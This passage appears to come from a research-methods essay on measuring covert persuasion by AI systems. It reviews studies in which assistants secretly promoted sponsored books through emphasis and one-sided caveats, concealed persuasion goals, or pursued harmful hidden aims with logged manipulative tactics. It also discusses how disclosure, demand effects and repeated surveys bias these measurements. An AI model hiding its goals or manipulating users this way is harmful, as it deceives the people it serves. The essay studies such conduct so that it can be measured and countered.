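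Checking each statement is not enough either, because an AI can mislead people by choosing which true things to say. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied AI shopping assistants instructed to promote sponsored books. Demonstrably false praise was only three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The assistants mostly relied on emphasis, much of which would have passed a fact-check. They wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book and were 55 percentage points more likely to add discouraging caveats to other books.

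Researchers should therefore also test what people believe about things the AI left out, such as the fund's withdrawal charge.

Many hidden goals concern values, and no fact settles whether, for example, a customer should care more about growth or safety. Researchers can still check the factual beliefs behind her preference, such as how often she thinks a fund has lost money. But an AI that plays on her fear of missing out might change how much she cares about safety without changing any of those beliefs, and an accuracy test would not detect that.

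A truth advantage of zero doesn't prove manipulation either. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and has good reason to trust her adviser will believe a true claim and a false one equally. The test measures both how the AI influences people and how well they can check what it tells them.

Finding out that an AI is wrong also doesn't reveal its goal. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people whose adviser had always been wrong rated honest mistakes 5.7 and instructions to mislead 5.9 as explanations, on seven-point scales. They knew something was wrong but could not tell whether the adviser was mistaken or had been told to mislead them.

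### Keeping the product after learning who sponsored it

Salvi and colleagues told people about the goal directly. They asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked with one of five AI models.

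| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Change in share keeping their book after learning about sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | −1.2 points |
| AI, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
| AI persuades, without disclosure | 61.2% | About −5 points |
| AI persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | −5.0 points |
| AI persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | About −5 points |

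Instructing the AI to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral AI. Hiding the intent made the AI less persuasive, because the models toned down their tactics, but it also made the promotion harder to notice. Without disclosure, 22.3 per cent of people reported some bias, compared with 14.6 per cent when the AI hid its intent.

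The labels made no significant difference to what people chose, but by calculation the true effect could be a reduction of up to about 12 points. The labelled and concealed conditions ran in February 2026, after the other three had finished, so differences between earlier and later participants could have affected the comparison.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again, and the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the three persuasion conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the AI had produced genuine conviction, which most people maintained even after they knew how it had influenced them.

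The five-point drop understates how often people changed their minds, because the percentages include people who had already taken the money or chosen an unsponsored book. If 35 per cent of people originally kept their book, a five-point drop means that one in seven of them changed their minds. If everyone who changed their mind had chosen a sponsored book, and people were equally likely to keep either kind, then nearly a quarter of those who had kept a sponsored book in the undisclosed condition gave it up.

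The choice is also between a book and a dollar, but the more relevant comparison is with the book the person would otherwise have picked. The software assigned sponsorship at random, so the sponsored books were probably as good as the others on average, and many people may have been content with a book the AI had talked them into. Researchers could instead let people return to the catalogue with the sponsored books labelled and count how many swap.

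The labelled group changed their minds as often as the others, which is also odd because they already knew that the chatbot would promote some products. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned more from the final explanation, which described the study as one about AI-driven manipulation, than from the labels. People may have changed their minds because of that description, or to please the researchers, more than because they learned of the sponsorship.

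### Disclosure before and during the conversation

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, told people about the chatbot's goal before the conversation started. In their study, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Using instructions from the study by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*, they told the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to mention that it was doing so.

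One group received no disclosure. Another saw a card and banners saying that they were talking with an AI. The last group saw the same notice, but their card also showed the policy the chatbot would promote and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its aim. Their banners also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
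|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| That the chatbot is an AI | 13.1 points |
| That it is an AI, with its goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

Telling people that the chatbot was an AI made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98 per cent of people in every group realised this anyway. Revealing the goal and instructions cut the shift by about half.

The chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups and no information about which disclosure a person had seen. The trial therefore comes close to separating the effect of concealment from that of tactics, which the earlier comparisons of hidden-goal and neutral AIs could not do. Unlike in an open-advocate condition, people also learned that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, which may have put them off more than the aim itself. The chatbot never argued against a policy, so a steering effect cannot be calculated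 from the results.

The card had a much clearer effect than the labels on sponsored books. One explanation is that a "Sponsored" label gives information about a product, whereas the card explained what the chatbot was trying to do and how. People choosing a free book also had less reason to resist.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal, using belief statements from the PUPPET study. They warned one group partway through, with a notice after the AI's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open a reply to see the relevant words highlighted, an explanation of the tactic and the goal it might serve.

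Beliefs shifted by 15.3 points towards the AI's goal without the warnings and by 3.3 with them. The warnings were unusually well informed because the AI recorded its intended tactic before writing each reply. When the researchers' software had to detect tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human readers barely more often than chance. The result therefore shows what a nearly ideal warning could achieve, and a real product might do much worse.

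At the end, the researchers told both groups about the hidden goal and asked again about the advice. This allows a comparison between people who learned about the manipulation during the conversation and people who learned about it only afterwards. On a seven-point scale, intention to act on the advice changed as follows:

| Group | Before the final disclosure | After the final disclosure |
|---|---|---|
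| No warnings during the conversation | 4.24 | 3.63 |
| Warnings during the conversation | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Telling people afterwards reduced their intention to follow the advice, but that intention remained higher than among people who were warned during the conversation. Smith and colleagues did not ask people to rate the belief again after the final disclosure, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point shift would have survived.

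What the test can show depends on when people are told the AI's goal. Telling them beforehand shows how much the AI would influence someone who knew its goal, but people who have been warned read and reply differently, so the conversation isn't the same. Telling them partway through shows whether they can still protect themselves, although their final beliefs mix influence from before and after the warning. Telling them afterwards is the only way to find out whether they endorse influence they have already experienced, but by then they may have acted on it, for example by signing a contract.

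### Why endorsement can mislead

People may stand by a change that they would have refused had they known its cause. A woman who has just bought a fund has a motive to believe that she chose well, and admitting that a seller fooled her is unpleasant. She may also have found new reasons for her belief since the AI convinced her that the fund was safe, such as how it fits her pension plans, and those reasons remain after she stops trusting the AI. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

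Disclosure can even increase compliance. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned about an adviser's bias gave the advice too much weight or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

The opposite error is to reject good arguments because of who made them. The chatbot in the trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr was instructed to use facts and evidence, and people who knew its goal mentally argued against it more. They may have dismissed some accurate information, but the researchers did not check. In the trial by Smith and colleagues, every AI had a harmful goal, so resistance always looked like success. A group that received the same warnings about an honest AI would have shown whether people also reject good advice. By the end, both groups were less comfortable acting on unchecked advice from AI assistants in general, so some of the distrust spread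 beyond the AI that had manipulated them.

Researchers could separate careful checking from general distrust by combining the accuracy and endorsement tests. They would randomly assign the AI a true or false answer to argue for, and randomly decide who learns that it has a hidden goal. The share of people adopting the AI's answer might look like this:

| | True answer | False answer | Truth advantage |
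|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Disclosure, if people check more carefully | 78% | 30% | 48 points |
| Disclosure, if people distrust everything | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

Disclosure halves acceptance of false answers in both cases, so a trial with only false answers could not distinguish the two cases. If disclosure comes after people have first answered, some of them should answer again without being told anything new, since a few will change their answers anyway.

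### A version for several sessions

All four studies measured influence within a single sitting. The following design for gradual influence is a proposal. Researchers would randomly give a fund adviser one of two opposite goals for five sessions, then vary when customers learn about it. The final steering effects might be:

| When customers learn the goal | Steering effect on the final rating |
|---|---|
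| After the final rating | 10 points |
| Just before the final rating, once all five sessions are over | 8 points |
| After the third session | 6 points |
| Before the first session | 4 points |

Customers who learn of the goal only at the end give up two of the 10 points, whereas an early warning would have prevented six. The four-point difference is influence that customers could have resisted with advance notice but keep when they find out too late. Asking only the late group whether they stand by their decision would miss those four points, and the small drop might be mistaken for strong endorsement.

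Some of those four points might be good advice that the early group rejected out of distrust. To check this, the researchers would have the adviser make one harmless factual claim in each session, randomly true or false, and calculate the truth advantage for each group. They would correct the false claims at the end. A second rating a week later would show whether people change their minds after having time to think.

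The benefit of an early warning may also fade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that a disclosure could lose its effect as people get used to it, so researchers would need to decide whether to repeat it in every session. They would also need to decide how soon to tell customers whether each claim was true. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, a bad record made the AI less persuasive only when people received that feedback. A customer who gets it after every session might stop trusting the adviser before anyone tells her its goal.

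## Demand effects and how they distort each measure

A customer who has just heard an AI praise a fund may raise her rating because she likes the fund more, or because she thinks the researchers want her to. In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne argued that people try to be good participants by working out what an experiment is for and behaving accordingly. He had been looking for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to continue, so he had them add up rows of random digits, tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They kept going for hours, and many assumed it was an endurance test.

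### How a demand effect arises

A demand effect can occur only if a participant guesses what the researchers expect, wants to help them or prove them wrong, and can adjust her response.

Suppose 40 out of 100 customers guess that the researchers expect ratings to rise. Of these, 25 add eight points to help the researchers, five subtract eight points because they dislike being predictable, and 10 don't change their answers. The average rises by (25 × 8 − 5 × 8) / 100 = 1.6 points, although nobody's opinion of the fund has changed. Researchers can reduce this error by hiding the hypothesis, by making people give something up to oblige, or by choosing an outcome that people can't adjust at will. For example, a customer who has never heard of the withdrawal charge can't name it on a knowledge test, even if she wants to help.

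She may also give in because she can tell that the AI is pushing her to invest, and agreeing may be the easiest way to be polite or end the conversation. This would happen with a real product too, so it is part of the influence that researchers want to measure. Agreeing to please the researchers is not part of that influence, because it would happen only in a study.

Where researchers record a customer's decision affects how much it reflects a wish to please the AI or the researchers. If she agrees to invest during the chat, she may be trying to please either. If she answers later on a page the AI can't see, she has less reason to keep giving in to it but may still want to help the researchers. The better choice depends on where people would make the real decision, because a company can profit from a customer's momentary politeness if the chat has a "buy" button, but often can't if she must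 fill in forms the next day.

### Why opposite goals do not remove the problem

Randomly giving the AI one of two opposite goals cancels out any demand effect that moves both groups the same way. But participants can usually see which way their own AI is pushing, and they may guess that the researchers expect them to follow it. The error then goes straight into the steering effect:

measured steering effect = true steering effect + (demand shift with goal A − demand shift with goal B) / 2

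Suppose the selling adviser really raises ratings by nine points and the savings adviser lowers them by five, so the steering effect is seven. If customers adjust their ratings to help the researcher, adding three points in the first group and subtracting three in the second, the researcher will record changes of +12 and −8, and a steering effect of 10.

Comparing a hidden-goal AI with an open advocate can introduce a different error. The open advocate announces its aim, so more people in that group may guess what the researchers expect. If they go along with it, the open advocate will seem more persuasive than it is, and the researchers will underestimate the effect of concealment. If they resist, the open advocate will seem less persuasive than it is, and the researchers will overestimate that effect.

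Repeated sessions give people more chances to guess the hypothesis. If a fifth of those who haven't yet guessed it do so in each session, 20 per cent will know it after the first session and 67 per cent after the fifth. The adviser's goal becomes more obvious if it mentions the same fund in every conversation, or if the researcher asks about that fund every time.

### Putting bounds on the error

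Researchers can't observe how a participant would have answered without thinking about what they expected. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) propose creating demand effects on purpose to estimate how large they could be. They tell some participants that they expect a high response and others that they expect a low one. If the method's assumptions hold, the answer without any demand effect lies between the two groups' results.

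Suppose these messages produce the following average ratings:

| | Researchers say they expect a low rating | Researchers say they expect a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with the AI | 58 | 64 |
| Control group | 49 | 52 |

The smallest possible treatment effect is 58 − 52 = 6 points, and the largest is 64 − 49 = 15. This range allows for the worst case, in which demand moves the two groups in opposite directions.

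The same method works for a steering effect. If ratings range from 50 to 54 with the selling adviser and from 30 to 35 with the savings adviser, the steering effect is between 7.5 points, or (50 − 35) / 2, and 12 points, or (54 − 30) / 2.

The method depends on three assumptions:

- On average, people move towards the stated expectation. If many of them rebel, the "high" message may produce the lower rating.
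- The messages are at least as powerful as the cues already present in the study. A mild hint can't bound a strong demand effect.
- The messages change only what people think the researchers want. If a message that the researchers expect high ratings makes someone think the fund must be good, her opinion has changed as well as her answer.

All three are harder to satisfy when the treatment is a conversation. A customer who reads the message before the conversation may ask the AI different questions, so researchers should show it afterwards, just before the final rating. A message such as "We expect this AI to make people keener on the fund" would also reveal the hidden goal, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing a chatbot's goal and instructions beforehand halved its effect. To avoid this, researchers could refer only to the rating and truthfully say that they expect people who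 read the message to give a higher rating than they otherwise would.

Across 11 standard tasks, de Quidt and colleagues estimated bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations and concluded that typical demand effects are probably modest. Given the spread of belief changes in Shen and colleagues' study, that is about three points. An effect of this size matters little if steering shifts beliefs by 10 points, but it is as large as the whole shift Lin and colleagues measured among American voters. In an earlier version of their paper, which describes about 19,000 participants, de Quidt and colleagues also examined how sensitivity to demand varies with the task, participants' attentiveness and whether the stakes are real. The tasks were laboratory games, such as dividing money with another person, so a study of AI persuasion should estimate its own bounds.

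### Whether survey participants act on what they know

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this problem in political science. They repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants. In one design, the name on a résumé indicated the applicant's race. In another, participants read about a welfare recipient described as unlucky.

Mummolo and Peterson randomly chose which participants to tell about the purpose of the experiment, and found that this information did not alter the treatment effects. Even paying participants to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce demand effects. The researchers concluded that participants have limited ability to adjust their behaviour to match researchers' expectations.

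The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses Gaurav Sood's less reassuring explanation, that the result may reflect inattention. People who barely read the questions won't respond to information about the hypothesis either. If he is right, demand effects could be larger in a study whose participants pay attention.

Conversing with an AI requires more attention than reading a short survey text. In experiments comparing AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to screen out people who did not engage. The persuasive conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. A participant who spends that long answering arguments for a policy probably knows which side their partner was on.

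A participant in a typical AI persuasion experiment also knows which answer would help the researchers. She rates a policy, hears arguments for it and rates it again, so she only has to give a higher number the second time. In the résumé experiment, a participant sees one applicant and doesn't know how people rated the other, so even if she knows the hypothesis, she may not know whether her own rating should be high or low. Mummolo and Peterson's findings are therefore weak evidence that demand effects are small in AI persuasion studies.

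Asking participants to rate the same thing twice may not create much of a demand effect by itself. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss this worry. But *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. What counts as good design differs from one measure to another.

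### Indirect evidence from AI experiments

In their published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the referees discuss ceiling effects, dropout and multiple testing at length but do not raise demand effects. The closest comment is from a referee who suspected that people on a survey platform, who expect to complete a task, may be more open to a chatbot's arguments than voters in a real campaign.

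According to the file, the researchers used a cover story, telling participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". This is hard to reconcile with Nature Asia's account, in which participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, though they may have worked that out during the conversation. Either way, the study is weaker evidence than it first seemed of how people respond to a persuader whose aim they know.

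Lin and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments in Canada and Poland that also provide evidence about demand effects, although that wasn't their purpose. They told some of the models not to use facts or evidence. One sample reply still clearly favored Mark Carney, a candidate for prime minister of Canada, comparing him to a seasoned captain steering a ship through rough water. Yet models with this instruction were significantly less persuasive. If participants had only been following the AI's evident direction, removing the facts should have made little difference. This doesn't rule out demand effects, because people may be more willing to go along with the AI when it has given them something to justify the change.

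Hackenburg and colleagues make the different argument that an effect lasting for months is hard to reconcile with participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In September 2026, five to 10 months after the conversation, 2,782 people from their attitude experiments rated the same policies again. The AI's effect among these people had fallen from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3.

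That is reasonable for the remaining 1.9 points, since few people would remember after 10 months which side a chatbot had taken. But it does little to explain the 11 points that disappeared, which may have been real changes of mind that faded, or answers that never reflected a change of mind.

Their comparison between persuaders is less vulnerable to demand effects. The AI and the human debaters argued for the same policies, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. Both groups could therefore see the same direction of persuasion, but the AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. A demand effect common to both groups can't explain that difference.

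### Attitude ratings

Participants lose nothing by changing a rating, so demand effects will usually exaggerate movement towards the AI's goal. On a divisive subject, the bias may be in the opposite direction if people don't want to look gullible.

A cover story can hide the hypothesis, but it may also change how persuasive the AI is. Telling people that an AI is neutral gives them a reason to believe it, which strengthens the influence the researchers are trying to measure. It is better to describe the study as, say, research on how people use financial advice, and make no claims about the adviser.

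The strongest remedy is to ask for the final rating in an apparently unrelated survey. A few days after the last session, the customer might receive a questionnaire on household finances, sent under another organisation's name, that asks her to rate 20 products, including the fund. She has no reason to connect it with the AI, so she has no reason to adjust her rating to fit what she thinks the researchers want.

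Presenting the second survey as unrelated to the first deceives the participant about who is using her answers. She agreed to two separate surveys, and the researchers combine them to study something she didn't know about. They can reduce the harm by asking at the start for permission to link her answers to other surveys, then explaining the connection at the end and letting her withdraw her data. If they ask for permission too explicitly, she may recognise the second survey when it arrives.

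### Donations and petitions

Hypothetical donations probably exaggerate the AI's effect even more than attitude ratings do, because an imaginary gift makes the participant look generous as well as helpful. With real donations, participants have to give up money to please the researchers.

In the first political-action experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a bonus, randomly set between 50p and £4, from which they could donate. The AI raised donations by 8p overall and by 12p among people with a bonus of £2 or £4. The effect therefore persisted when people had more money to lose, though people might give a few extra pence just to please someone.

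Participants can guess the hypothesis even when a study measures donations of real money. Someone who talks with an AI about a charity and then sees a donation button can easily connect the two. Researchers could instead give participants the money, wait several days, and have the charity send its own appeal with a code that identifies only the recipient's experimental group. This would also bring the measure closer to ordinary fundraising, but so few people might donate that the study would need a much larger sample.

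The ethical problem is that manipulation then has real consequences. Researchers can refund a donation after explaining the study, but other acts are harder to undo. In the petition experiments, the software passed each signatory's details to the campaign's website, and the researchers kept no copy. This protected people's privacy, but it would also make it hard for the researchers to withdraw a signature that someone regretted.

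A vote can't be withdrawn. The election study deliberately explained the experiment to participants before polling day to avoid affecting their votes, according to the reply to a referee who asked about real behaviour. It therefore had only self-reports, the measure most exposed to demand effects.

### Personal disclosures

People in a study may reveal more than they would to a commercial chatbot, because they trust the researchers to protect their data and think answering questions is their job. Others may reveal less, or invent details, because they know a stranger will read the transcript.

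These tendencies partly cancel out when researchers compare a data-gathering AI with a no-goal AI. But the data-gathering AI asks more questions, which gives obliging participants more chances to answer, so the comparison will probably overstate how much data the AI would collect outside the study.

The best remedy is unobtrusive measurement, in which researchers give people a task that seems to be the point of the study and count disclosures in the background. Zhan and colleagues came close to this by describing their study only in general terms.

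Not telling participants that disclosure is the outcome has an unusually serious drawback, because they reveal real secrets, sometimes other people's. Researchers could have software count the types of information during the conversation and delete the text immediately. They could not then check the software's counts, so they might keep a small sample of transcripts from people who give permission afterwards.

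### Trust scales

Participants may assume that the researchers built the chatbot and rate it kindly out of politeness. If this raises scores equally whichever goal the chatbot has, it won't change the steering effect. It can still create a false difference between a warm chatbot and a cold one, because participants whose chatbot keeps expressing affection can guess that the researchers want to know whether they like it.

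Researchers can discourage flattering ratings by saying truthfully that another organisation made the underlying model and that criticism is as useful as praise. A better remedy is to replace the rating with a choice that affects the customer's pay. For example, she could earn money for each correct answer to a set of financial questions and decide whether to accept the adviser's suggestions. Accepting a suggestion she doubts, just to please the researchers, would then reduce her expected pay.

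Some of the suggestions have to be wrong, so the researchers would be giving a participant false financial information that she might use. They should choose questions unrelated to her own decisions and correct every error before she leaves.

### Belief trajectories

Demand effects can make a constant effect look like one that grows. Suppose the AI has a true steering effect of four points in every session. If a fifth of the participants who haven't yet guessed the hypothesis guess it in each session, and everyone who has guessed it moves their rating five points in the AI's direction, the measured effect will grow as more people guess.

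| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who have guessed | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 67% |
| True steering effect | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Added by demand | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Measured steering effect | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

A researcher would see the effect rise by almost half and might conclude that the AI was gradually winning people over.

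Researchers can test for demand effects by telling some participants, before one randomly chosen survey, what rating they expect. In this example, saying they expect a rating closer to the AI's position would add four points in the first session, when 80 per cent of people haven't guessed this, but only 1.6 in the fifth. If the message's effect shrinks over time, that would suggest that demand explains some of the growth. However, given the spread of belief changes that Shen and colleagues found, a study would need about 11,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that decline.

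A cheaper check is to ask a different random group of participants after each session what they think the study is testing. The question encourages them to speculate, so researchers should leave that group's later ratings out of the main analysis. If the share of correct guesses stays near zero for five sessions, demand effects are unlikely to have produced the rise.

Keeping the hypothesis hidden for that long exposes people to an AI with an undisclosed goal for weeks, and they may act on its advice during that time. Researchers can limit the danger by using invented funds, but customers then have less reason to care about the advice. If the funds are real, the researchers need a rule for stepping in when someone is about to invest.

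### Endorsement after disclosure

When researchers reveal that an AI had a hidden goal, they also signal how a sensible person ought to react. Someone who has just read that a chatbot manipulated her may withdraw her support for its advice because that seems to be the right answer. This demand effect makes people's endorsement look weaker than it is. Warning people about a chatbot's instructions before a conversation creates a similar problem, since it may suggest that the researchers want them to resist.

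A placebo disclosure can help separate the two reactions. The researchers would tell one group about the AI's hidden goal and the other, in an equally serious tone, something true but irrelevant, such as which country the AI's servers were in. Both groups would then have the same chance to reconsider. If 20 per cent change their decision after learning the goal and eight per cent after learning about the servers, learning the goal accounts for the difference of 12 percentage points. Some demand may remain, because only the hidden goal sounds like a reason to change.

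Letting people act on their second thoughts would reduce demand effects further. A customer who only rates her regret can say whatever sounds wise, but one who can move real money out of the fund has to decide whether she wants to. The placebo group must wait longer to learn that the AI had a hidden goal, so the researchers should tell its members as soon as they have made their second choice and then let them choose again.

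## Panel conditioning, dropout and simulated users

A customer might rate a fund before the first of five conversations and again after each conversation, answering the same question six times in two weeks. The repetition may change her opinion or the way she reports it. If she gets bored or suspicious and leaves the study, the researcher loses her remaining answers. Simulated users, which are language models playing the part of customers, don't drop out and can be run without a record of earlier surveys, but they may not respond to persuasion as people do.

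### How answering questions changes people

Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012) argue in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* that social scientists should worry more about panel conditioning. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2022) distinguish learning how surveys work in general from learning what a particular survey asks, and the fund adviser's customer can learn both.

A question about the fund may prompt her to think about it properly for the first time, or to look up its charges. NORC, an American research organisation, notes that time to think can make later answers more accurate, but earlier surveys can also change people's real attitudes and behaviour. She may remember her last answer and repeat it, to seem consistent or to save effort. She may also learn which answers make the questionnaire shorter. Halpern-Manners's 2013 dissertation, also called *Panel Conditioning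 in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, gives the example of someone who finds that reporting a job leads to many questions about work, and next time claims not to have one.

Stating an intention can also change what people do. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. In 1987, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that asking people whether they expected to vote made them more likely to vote. A customer who tells researchers that she will probably invest may later do so partly because she said it. The effect may be weaker for buying a fund, because most people think they ought to vote but may not feel they ought to invest.

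Halpern-Manners looked for conditioning in the General Social Survey, an American survey that interviews the same people up to three times, two years apart. He compared the 2008 answers of 1,536 people in their second interview with those of 1,581 people in their first. People who keep answering surveys differ from people who stop, so he included first-time respondents only if they took part again in 2010.

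The two groups gave significantly different answers to 35 of 297 questions, when chance alone would produce about 15. Some of the differences were large:

| Answer in 2008 | First interview | Second interview |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Thought public assistance for Black Americans was about right | 43.6% | 53.5% |
| Agreed that people have a right to make hateful speeches in public | 60.8% | 67.1% |
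| Correctly answered a question about the source of radioactivity | 79.4% | 84.8% |

The radioactivity result was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests, and most questions showed no significant difference at all. But these people had gone two years without an interview, whereas studies of AI influence often question people every day or every week. In a separate experiment, Halpern-Manners resurveyed members of an internet panel after a month or a year, and conditioning tended to be stronger when the surveys were closer together.

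### The Solomon four-group design

In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to measure how much a first survey affects an experiment's result. Researchers randomly decide who receives the treatment and, separately, who answers questions beforehand. In a study of the fund adviser, the average final ratings might be:

| | Talked with the AI | Did not | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
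| Rated the fund beforehand | 62 | 52 | 10 |
| Did not rate it beforehand | 57 | 51 | 6 |

The AI raises ratings by 10 points among people who rated the fund first and by 6 points among people who didn't, so 4 of the 10 points depend on the first rating. Outside a study, nobody asks customers to rate a fund before they consult an adviser. Six points is therefore the better estimate of the AI's effect in ordinary use, and a study that included only people who rated the fund first would overstate that effect by two-thirds.

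If participants started at 50 on average, comparing the four groups also accounts for the whole 12-point rise in the first cell. One point comes from the passage of time (51 − 50), one from the first rating alone (52 − 51), six from the AI alone (57 − 51) and four from combining the two (62 − 52 − 57 + 51).

The design doesn't show why the combination matters. The first rating may have made customers pay more attention to what the AI said about the fund, or helped them guess what the researchers expected. It may also have changed the conversation, since someone who has just rated a fund is more likely to ask about it. This last possibility doesn't arise in an ordinary survey experiment, where everyone reads the same text.

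Detecting those four points reliably would take at least 3,800 people, given the spread of belief changes that Shen and colleagues found. The real number would be higher, because groups with no first rating lack a baseline that could reduce random variation.

For a study of several sessions, researchers can randomise how often people answer questions as well as which goal the AI has. After five sessions, they might find these steering effects:

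| When customers rate the fund | Final steering effect |
|---|---|
| Before the first session and after every session | 10 points |
| Before the first session and after the last | 9 points |
| After the last session only | 7 points |

In this example, the first rating adds two points and the four surveys in the middle add one more. Researchers can track how the effect develops in the customers who answer every time, and use those who answer only at the end to judge how far to trust its final size. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the three-point difference between these two schedules would require about 1,700 people.

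Each customer could instead answer only once, after a randomly chosen session. Averaging the answers given after each session produces a trajectory free of panel conditioning, but it can't show how any one person changed. With 1,000 customers, each point on the trajectory would average the answers of about 200 people instead of 1,000, which more than doubles its standard error.

### Evidence that a first survey usually does little harm

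*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) persuaded many political scientists to stop worrying about the effects of first surveys. It compared the same experiments with and without repeated questions. An earlier version, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reports that repeating questions made estimates much more precise and introduced "little to no bias". *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* describes a larger partial replication, which ran six classic experiments in each of three samples of American adults, 13,163 people in all.

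This is good evidence for asking people to rate a belief before a single conversation. The gain in precision is large, and the four-point interaction in the Solomon example would be unusual. A small bias could still go unnoticed, because detecting an interaction takes far more people than detecting a treatment effect of the same size.

The evidence applies less well to a study with five sessions and a survey after each. Participants in a typical survey experiment read a short text and answer the second question minutes after the first, so they don't have two weeks to look things up, get tired of the questions or grow used to the researchers.

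Clifford and colleagues' advice also covers within-subject designs, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, but these designs are poorly suited to measuring gradual influence. A customer who spends a week with the selling adviser and a week with the savings adviser carries the first adviser's influence into the second week. If the selling adviser's influence lasts longer, the comparison is biased even when researchers randomize the order.

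### What repeated questions do to each measure

As with demand effects, giving the AI opposite goals removes only the conditioning that shifts both groups' answers equally. People's wish to be consistent can weaken the AI's measured effect itself. A customer's opinion might rise by three points in each session, while each time she moves her answer only halfway from her previous answer to her present opinion:

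| | Before | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her opinion | 40 | 43 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 55 |
| Her answer | 40 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 46.4 | 49.2 | 52.1 |

Her answers understate the first session's change by half and the total change by about a fifth. They also make steady influence seem to speed up, because the reported gain grows from 1.5 points to 2.9. In the savings group, consistency with earlier answers reduces the reported change in the opposite direction, so the measured steering effect shrinks too. Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding earlier answers and rotating differently worded questions about the same belief.

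Trust scores can rise because people get used to the study. Halpern-Manners suggests that people who come through one interview unharmed become less suspicious of the next, which would fit the fall in refusals to give phone information. The same familiarity could make people tell a chatbot more in the fifth session than in the first, even if they don't trust the chatbot any more.

This matters for the five-day Google DeepMind trial of personalised chatbots, where closeness and perceived competence rose in all three groups. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues attribute these increases mainly to repeated exposure to the AI, but every group also answered questions daily, so the trial cannot separate the two effects. Some questions were asked only before the first session and after the last. One of these measured acceptance of sharing intimate information with AI, which rose by an average of 0.74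 points. Asking twice instead of daily makes it harder for participants to repeat an earlier answer, but by the second time they had answered related questions about closeness and disclosure throughout the trial.

The most useful extra group would have talked with the AI every day and answered questions only on the last day. If its closeness ratings had matched those of people who answered daily, the daily questions could not explain much of the rise. A group that answered questions without using an AI would help less, because its members could not sensibly rate their closeness to a chatbot they had never used. The daily questions are less likely to distort comparisons between the trial's three groups, since all three answered the same ones.

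People tire of repeated requests for money. If average donations fall from 30p in the first session to 15p in the fifth, the AI may be losing its influence, or people may feel they have given enough. Fatigue also makes a steering effect look smaller, because two groups that have both nearly stopped giving cannot differ much. It is better to ask each person once, after a randomly chosen session.

Knowledge tests have the opposite problem, because being asked a question can prompt people to look up the answer. A customer who is asked whether the fund charges for early withdrawal may check afterwards. She then answers correctly next time, and an adviser that concealed the charge seems to have done no harm. Researchers should save such questions for the end of the study.

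Fatigue can also make beliefs look stable. In the Talk2AI data, from a study of four weekly conversations in Italy, Carrillo and colleagues excluded people who gave identical answers to all 24 psychological questions in a session. That check would not catch someone who varied those answers but left the conviction slider in the same place every week to finish sooner.

### Who leaves, and why it matters

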